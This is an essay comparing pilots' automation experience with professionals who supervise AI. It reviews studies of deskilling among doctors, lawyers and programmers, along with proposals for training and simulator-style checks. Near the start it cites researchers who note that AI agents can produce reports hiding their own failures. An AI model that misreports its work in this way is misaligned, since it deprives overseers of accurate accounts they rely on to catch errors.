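The checking tools can fail silently too. Gan and Gan note that code may compile and run even when a security scanner has failed to analyse it, so an engineer may not realise that a check is missing. The stall warning on Flight 447 was similarly misleading because it stopped while the aircraft was still stalled. Mitchell and colleagues say that agents can also produce reports that hide their own failures. The researchers cite work in which experienced developers took shortcuts, such as assuming code was correct because it had passed its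 tests.

How often AI makes mistakes affects how closely a lawyer checks its drafts, as well as the quality of the briefs. If one draft in ten contains a serious error, a lawyer who handles 50 briefs a year will encounter about five and learn to expect them. If the rate falls to one in 500, the same lawyer will encounter one every ten years on average. Clients are almost certainly better off with the second system, but the lawyer, much like a pilot on a long flight, encounters errors so rarely that they may have stopped checking for them.

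### Checking the answer and learning from it

A pilot who doubts one altimeter can check another, and the aircraft has a definite altitude. Mitchell and colleagues point out that generated text and code often have no single correct answer to compare them with. Two good lawyers could disagree about which argument a brief should lead with. Code is easier to check than a brief because engineers can run it, though tests find only the problems that someone thought to test for.

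A second AI system could check the first, much as one pilot monitors the other. This should help if the two make different mistakes, but systems that learned from similar material may make some of the same ones, and then their agreement is little evidence that either is right. Nearly all the pilots in Casner's experiment trusted a false airspeed when every display agreed on it.

Pilots also find out quickly whether they were right. If the aircraft levels off at the wrong altitude, the crew can see it within seconds and air traffic control may ask about it. The lawyer may wait months for the court's decision, which may not reveal which paragraph lost the case. If the parties settle, the lawyer may never learn of the missing ruling. In longer projects, a flawed inference can spread through later tasks before anyone notices, and *Beyond Automation* (2025) warns that people then have trouble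 tracing the damage to its source. Slow feedback makes it hard to learn when to trust a tool, even for someone who reviews its output every day.

### A tool without a fixed set of modes

An autopilot has a limited number of modes, and a manual describes what each one does, yet many 777 pilots misunderstood HOLD. The lawyer has no such list for generative AI, which can draft a contract, summarise a deposition or translate a letter, and success at one task is little evidence of success at the others. The system can also give different answers to the same request, so a successful trial run is weaker evidence than it would be for an autopilot.

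The lawyer's knowledge of the tool may not last either. A pilot who moves to a new aircraft takes a course and passes a check before carrying passengers, but a software supplier can replace an AI model overnight. A lawyer who had learned that the old model made mistakes with dates may not know what to check in the new one. Endsley told the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority that people are especially bad at guessing how a system will behave when it changes over time. Such changes also make it hard to write a fixed procedure for when the tool goes wrong, like the one pilots have for unreliable airspeed.

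Taking over by hand is also a different task with generative AI. A lawyer who no longer trusts the draft can write a new one, given enough time and knowledge of the subject. An engineer may have to repair thousands of lines that nobody on the team wrote, and one programmer quoted by Simkute and colleagues reported understanding generated code less well than their own. A pilot who takes over has one aircraft to fly, but an engineer who has been directing ten agents can't do all their work by hand. The engineer may have to stop some of that work, which a pilot in the air cannot do.

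### Licences, manual training and simulators

Airline pilots are licensed, learn to fly by hand first and take regular simulator checks. US nuclear reactor operators have a similar system. Most professions that have taken up generative AI have only parts of such a system.

Doctors' training and licensing are fairly close to those of pilots. Doctors need a licence and spend years treating patients under supervision, and some practise on simulators. Gan and Gan cite research in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific clinical skills better than traditional training. US lawyers typically pass a bar exam once. Most states then require continuing education, but nobody regularly tests whether a lawyer can still research and draft a brief unaided. Software engineers usually need no licence.

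*Are We Becoming Children of the MagentAI?*, the rud.is blog post that introduced Rudis's paper, says that technology workers have "no regulatory body forcing us to maintain our skills". That is true, but the contrast with pilots is smaller than the post implies, because the rules for pilots do little to protect their mental skills.

Training people to do the work by hand first falls partly to universities. *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (2026) argues that engineering courses have largely ignored research on supervising automation because their graduates used to produce the work themselves. *Teaching Intro AI When the Tools Can Do the Homework* (2026), an account of a redesigned university course, recommends that teachers train "pilots, not competitors to the autopilot". Students build some classic AI programs by hand so they can later judge what the tools produce. The paper presents this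 as one teacher's reading of the experience rather than a finding.

Employers could copy the pilots' system without waiting for a regulator. Hasan and colleagues suggest withholding AI tools from new staff until they have shown they can do the basic work, and regularly giving people assignments where AI is restricted. They also mention that the law firm Crowell & Moring made AI training compulsory. Such training is closer to a course on the flight management computer than to hand-flying practice, so a firm would need both AI training and assignments where AI is restricted.

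The European Union's AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk AI systems to have them overseen by people with the necessary competence, training and authority, once its rules for those systems apply. But Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how those people should stay competent while AI does the routine work.

Simulator checks may be the easiest part of airline practice to copy. Open University Business School's *Flight Deck to Desktop* recommends that managers corrupt an AI system's input data or slow the system down every three months, then time how long the team takes to notice and recover. A law firm could run an even simpler test, at far less than the cost of a flight simulator, by planting an invented case in one draft and removing a crucial ruling from another.

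It would have the same weakness, though. As Bainbridge warned, no simulator can include a fault that nobody has thought of. The firm would have to keep changing its planted errors as the models changed, because a lawyer who is good at spotting invented cases may be unprepared for a brief in which every case is real but the reasoning is wrong.

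## What does the pilots' record predict for professionals who supervise AI?

The pilots' record suggests that people who supervise AI will keep some skills much longer than others, and that recent practice will protect their skills better than seniority. Researchers have tested parts of this on doctors, lawyers and programmers. Their clearest result is that people often learn less when AI does the work for them. Whether experts lose skills they already have is much less certain. The best-known study found a drop within three months, but a later one found no lasting loss.

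The record supports five predictions, the last more weakly than the others:

1. People keep routine skills longer than the ability to diagnose problems and keep track of the work. Casner's 747 pilots steered reasonably well by hand but lost their place when they had to navigate without the computer.
2. Recent practice matters more than years of experience. Short-haul first officers hand-flew more accurately than long-haul captains with four times their flight hours.
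3. People who follow the machine's work closely lose less. The 747 pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors.
4. Overall results can improve while unaided skill falls. The newest jets have the best safety record, although long-haul captains on one of them hand-flew less precisely than colleagues who landed more often.
5. People who learned by hand first keep a base that later trainees may lack. This is an extrapolation, because the pilots in the simulator studies had all learned to fly by hand.

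### Did AI make experienced doctors worse?

The most direct evidence of experts losing skill comes from studies of colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera. One aim is to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI in these studies, which is not generative, marks suspicious spots on the video, and the doctor decides whether they matter.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres. All had done at least 2,000 colonoscopies, according to Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026). The centres introduced AI at the end of 2021 and from then on used it in a random selection of colonoscopies.

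The researchers looked only at colonoscopies done without AI. In the three months before the AI arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of them (226 of 795). In the three months after, they found one in 22.4 percent (145 of 648). The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

The study was observational, so something else could have changed between the two periods. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* lists the critics' main objections: the patients in the two periods differed in ways that affect detection, and the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. Two other measures, the number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly.

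Age and sex probably do not explain the fall in adenoma detection. The odds ratio for the second period compared with the first was 0.73 in the raw figures and 0.69 in the researchers' model, which took age and sex into account. That adjustment matters because, as HMP Global Learning Network reports, the odds of finding an adenoma were 3.6 times as high in patients aged 60 or over as in younger ones. Other differences between the patients, such as why they needed a colonoscopy, could still explain some of the fall.

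The drop was larger at centres that started with higher detection rates, according to The Hospitalist. The researchers thought this showed that even highly skilled doctors can be affected. The larger drop could also be regression to the mean. If a centre's rate is high over three months partly by luck, it will tend to fall in the next three, with or without AI.

Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may have searched less carefully rather than lost any skill. Three months is a short time, and they were still doing some colonoscopies without AI. In a letter about the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggested that doctors who get used to AI spend less effort scanning every frame and more on exposing the whole bowel lining. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov cited an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when the AI was on, which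 they thought was because the doctors were waiting for the AI's marks instead of searching. Budzyń's group replied that they had designed their study to generate hypotheses and that it could not settle the question.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested how doctors perform after they stop using AI. The study followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and recorded how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across.

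| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced (over 1,000 earlier colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95 percent confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish figure of 0.69 is below that range, so a lasting loss that large is unlikely, although the two studies measured slightly different things.

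The Norwegian result is less reassuring than it looks. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may have paid it little attention and had little chance to become dependent on it. The less experienced doctors were still learning, so their improvement could have hidden a loss of skill, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Both studies could also be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade after doctors stop using it.

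*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI "degrades the overseer". That may be true, but it goes further than the medical evidence.

### Which skills would experts lose first?

An older study seems to contradict the prediction that routine skills last. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, studied accountants who had spent more than a decade using an automated accounting system that did not use AI. Scientific American reports that when they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

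But "routine" means something different in a cockpit than in accounting. An accountant's routine task is probably more like the step-by-step procedures that trainees forgot in the 1971 experiment than like holding an aircraft's speed by hand.

The pilots' record applies only partly to office work. Pilots kept a physical skill that gives constant feedback, and lawyers, accountants and programmers have few such skills. Much of their work resembles the navigation and diagnosis that the 747 pilots did badly, so they have less reason than pilots to expect to keep their everyday skills.

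Colonoscopy requires both kinds of skill, because the doctor has to guide the camera through the bowel and spot adenomas. Researchers could test the prediction by checking whether doctors who miss more adenomas still guide the camera as well as before. So far they have mostly studied detection.

### Programmers who learned less with AI

Some of the best experiments on AI test people learning something new, rather than experts who might lose a skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once, with or without an AI assistant. None had used Trio before, but more than half had been coding for at least seven years.

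The programmers had up to 35 minutes for two exercises and then took a quiz about Trio without using AI. Those who had used AI for the exercises averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for the others, according to Anthropic. The AI users were not significantly faster at the exercises. The people without AI scored higher on the quiz at every level of coding experience.

Anthropic employed one of the two researchers and supported the other through a fellowship. The result was inconvenient for the company because it sells AI coding tools.

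In the blog post *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke reasonably questions whether Shen and Tamkin's study proves that AI makes people "slower and dumber", as many readers assumed. The quiz came straight after the exercises, so it measured what people learned in one session. Someone who used Trio with AI every day might still learn it eventually. The researchers also told participants to finish as fast as possible, which may have encouraged them to let the AI write the code. But participants used a chatbot, and the researchers expect people to learn even less with coding agents, because working out what to ask the chatbot made them think.

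The gap was largest on questions about finding errors and smallest on questions about reading code. The people without AI had run into more errors during the exercises and had to fix them themselves. This seems to fit the prediction that diagnosis suffers most, but the quiz had no questions on writing code, so we can't tell from it whether routine work holds up better. The comparison between question types was also not planned in advance.

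### Does following the AI's work help?

Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the people who had used AI by how they used it.

| Use of AI | People | Quiz score | Minutes on the exercises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Repeatedly asked it to check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 |
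| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

People who tried to understand what the AI was doing scored about as well as people without AI, which supports the prediction that following the machine's work protects skill. The results also narrow that prediction, because constantly interacting with the AI is not enough. Those who kept asking it to fix their code spent the longest on the exercises and learned the least.

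The groups are tiny, though, and people chose how to use the AI. The programmers who asked for explanations may have been the most curious or able, and would have done well on the quiz anyway. Casner's finding about mind-wandering has the same weakness.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) describes an experiment in which recruiters who got a high-quality AI tool disengaged, deferred to it and stopped improving. A better tool could therefore make it harder for professionals to keep paying attention, as a reliable autopilot does for pilots.

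Researchers could test the prediction by randomly assigning some experts to write down their own answer before seeing the AI's, then comparing all the experts' unaided work a year later. Without such an experiment, the advice to stay engaged is sensible but unproven.

### Can results improve while skills get worse?

Yao cites a short experiment in which access to ChatGPT raised high school students' grades on practice problems by 48 percent but lowered their grades on a later exam without AI by 17 percent. A teacher who saw only the practice grades would have thought the students were doing very well.

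*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) found much the same in a series of randomised trials with 1,222 people, on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. AI helped at first, but afterwards people did worse without it and were more likely to give up. Giving up sooner is a loss of effort, which may pass more quickly than a loss of skill. But people who give up early get less practice, so over time they could lose skill too.

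The evidence for professionals is mixed. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, a Danish trial of 795 patients, found that doctors detected adenomas in 59.1 percent of colonoscopies with AI and 46.6 percent without it. Together with the Polish study, this trial seems to fit the pilots' record, which predicts that hospitals will find more adenomas while their doctors get worse at finding them alone.

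However, trials like this can make AI look better than it is. Suppose doctors found adenomas in 28 percent of colonoscopies before AI arrived, and now find them in 22 percent without it and 28 percent with it. A trial would show a gain of six percentage points from AI, although patients are no better off than before. Budzyń's group raised this possibility in their reply to the letters. To find out whether results have improved, researchers have to compare doctors using AI with the same doctors before they ever used it.

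In the Norwegian study, the less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI than they had before and showed no significant loss afterwards, so AI seems to have helped them without eroding their skills. Yao cites a more encouraging study of call-centre workers. When their AI assistant broke down, they still handled chats faster than they had before they got it.

### Do people need to learn by hand first?

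The usual argument for learning by hand is that people can't check work they couldn't have done themselves. Cline (2026) applies this argument to lawyers. An experienced lawyer notices that a draft has missed an important ruling because she once made that mistake and someone corrected her. A junior lawyer who has only reviewed AI drafts has no such memory. AI also improves the weakest lawyers' work the most, which may hide the gaps in their skills until they have to work without it.

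The best test so far is an experiment that gave some practising patent lawyers a specialised AI tool for drafting and critiquing patent claims. Autor and colleagues (2025) registered the plan in *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, and Yao reports the results. After three months, the senior lawyers who had used AI did better than the control group on a task done without AI. The juniors showed no gain on average, but their scores were more often either good or poor. Autor's group thinks AI sped up learning for some juniors and replaced it for others.

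This fits the idea that people with a base of skill get more out of AI. It also counts against simple skill decay, because the seniors' unaided work improved. But besides having learned differently, the seniors were older, had remained after years of selection and knew more law than the juniors, so the study compares experience levels, much like a comparison of captains with cadets. It included nobody from a generation that had never drafted a patent claim by hand.

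Yao's own study comes closer to comparing generations. It follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. The data don't record who used AI, so Yao looked for signs of it, such as solving more problems on the first attempt and making fewer quick fixes. After the release of ChatGPT, users who were one standard deviation higher on a measure of these signs gained about 18 fewer rating points, roughly 6 percent of the average gain.

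That result applies to users with no record of competing in two elite contests that ban AI. Among users who had competed, the association was smaller and not statistically significant. The difference between the two groups was close to zero for users who joined the site before AI coding tools and largest for those who joined most recently.

In one of the elite contests, the association reversed. Among people who had started in the AI era, those who had moved furthest towards the AI-like pattern tended to be on higher-scoring teams (p = .055). Yao suggests that qualifying rounds without AI let through people who use it to support their practice and keep out those who use it to avoid practising. If that is right, starting with AI does not make weak skills inevitable. But the shift in how people practised did not clearly begin with the release of either GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT, so some of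 it may be unrelated to AI.

Trainees can also lose practice because their seniors no longer need their help. Yao describes research on robotic surgery, where the expert at the console could do more of the operation alone, so trainees took part less. The approved ways of learning stopped working, and some trainees found their own ways to practise. Airlines have partly avoided this problem because an airliner still needs two pilots, so a new first officer gets real landings to fly. A law firm that uses AI for drafting may have no similar reason to give that work to its juniors.

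Learners may also learn something false. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) calls this mis-skilling, as distinct from losing a skill or never gaining one. It cites a study in which medical students who saw misleading AI explanations diagnosed cases less accurately than students who saw none, and their confidence stopped matching their accuracy. The study shows that the explanations misled the students at the time, but not that the students kept believing them. False beliefs can persist, as they did among the many 777 pilots who misunderstood the autothrottle.

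### When AI help improved later unaided work

Like the patent lawyers and call-centre workers, some law students did better without AI after using it. In an experiment described in University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*, some students synthesised legal material with AI and others did so unaided. On a later task, everyone had to apply the law without AI, and the students who had used it earlier did better.

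The AI had probably helped the students understand the material. That is useful, but it doesn't show that they could have synthesised the next set of cases on their own, because the later task tested something else. The experiment also used structured tasks and students who hadn't relied on AI for long. According to the blog Midwest Frontier AI, the researchers warn that skills may atrophy with long-term use.

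In another part of the experiment, everyone used AI to revise a memo. The weaker memos improved and the stronger ones got worse. AI may therefore help or hurt a lawyer's work, depending on the lawyer and the stage at which they use it.

Older tools also give some grounds for optimism. Chess players who trained with computers gained roughly 11 rating points a year, mostly among weaker players, in research that Yao cites. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cites two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' problem-solving. But generative AI can do the whole exercise, whereas a chess computer replaces the opponent and leaves the player to find the moves, and a calculator leaves the student to decide what to calculate.

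In the high school study, however, a version of the AI that gave hints instead of answers raised practice grades without lowering exam grades. A tool's effect on skill may depend mostly on which part of the work it leaves to the learner.

Many professionals feel that AI has taught them something. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) reports a survey of 331 Microsoft developers in which 37 percent described doing work that had been beyond their reach, and some said they had learned new skills. They may well have, but a survey can't separate what they learned from what they can do only with AI.

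### What nobody has tested yet

No study here tests whether recent practice matters more than years of experience. The Polish doctors were all experienced, and the Norwegian study compared doctors by experience but not by how much unaided work they had done recently. The patent lawyers' results could suggest that experience matters more, since only the seniors gained. An employer could find out by randomly assigning experienced staff to do a tenth or a third of their work without AI, then testing everyone after a year.

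It is also too early to know what happens to people who never learn to do the work without AI. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so someone who started a four-year degree the following autumn has completed only about three years of it. Almost no one has yet had AI available throughout both their professional training and several years of work.

Once there are professionals who trained with AI from the start, researchers may have trouble finding a comparison group that trained without it. In the first of Shen and Tamkin's trial runs, 35 percent of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the second, about a quarter still did, despite stricter instructions. Keeping a group off AI will be much harder over a whole degree or apprenticeship. Professions that want to avoid the gap in aviation's records would have to start recording now what their trainees can do unaided.
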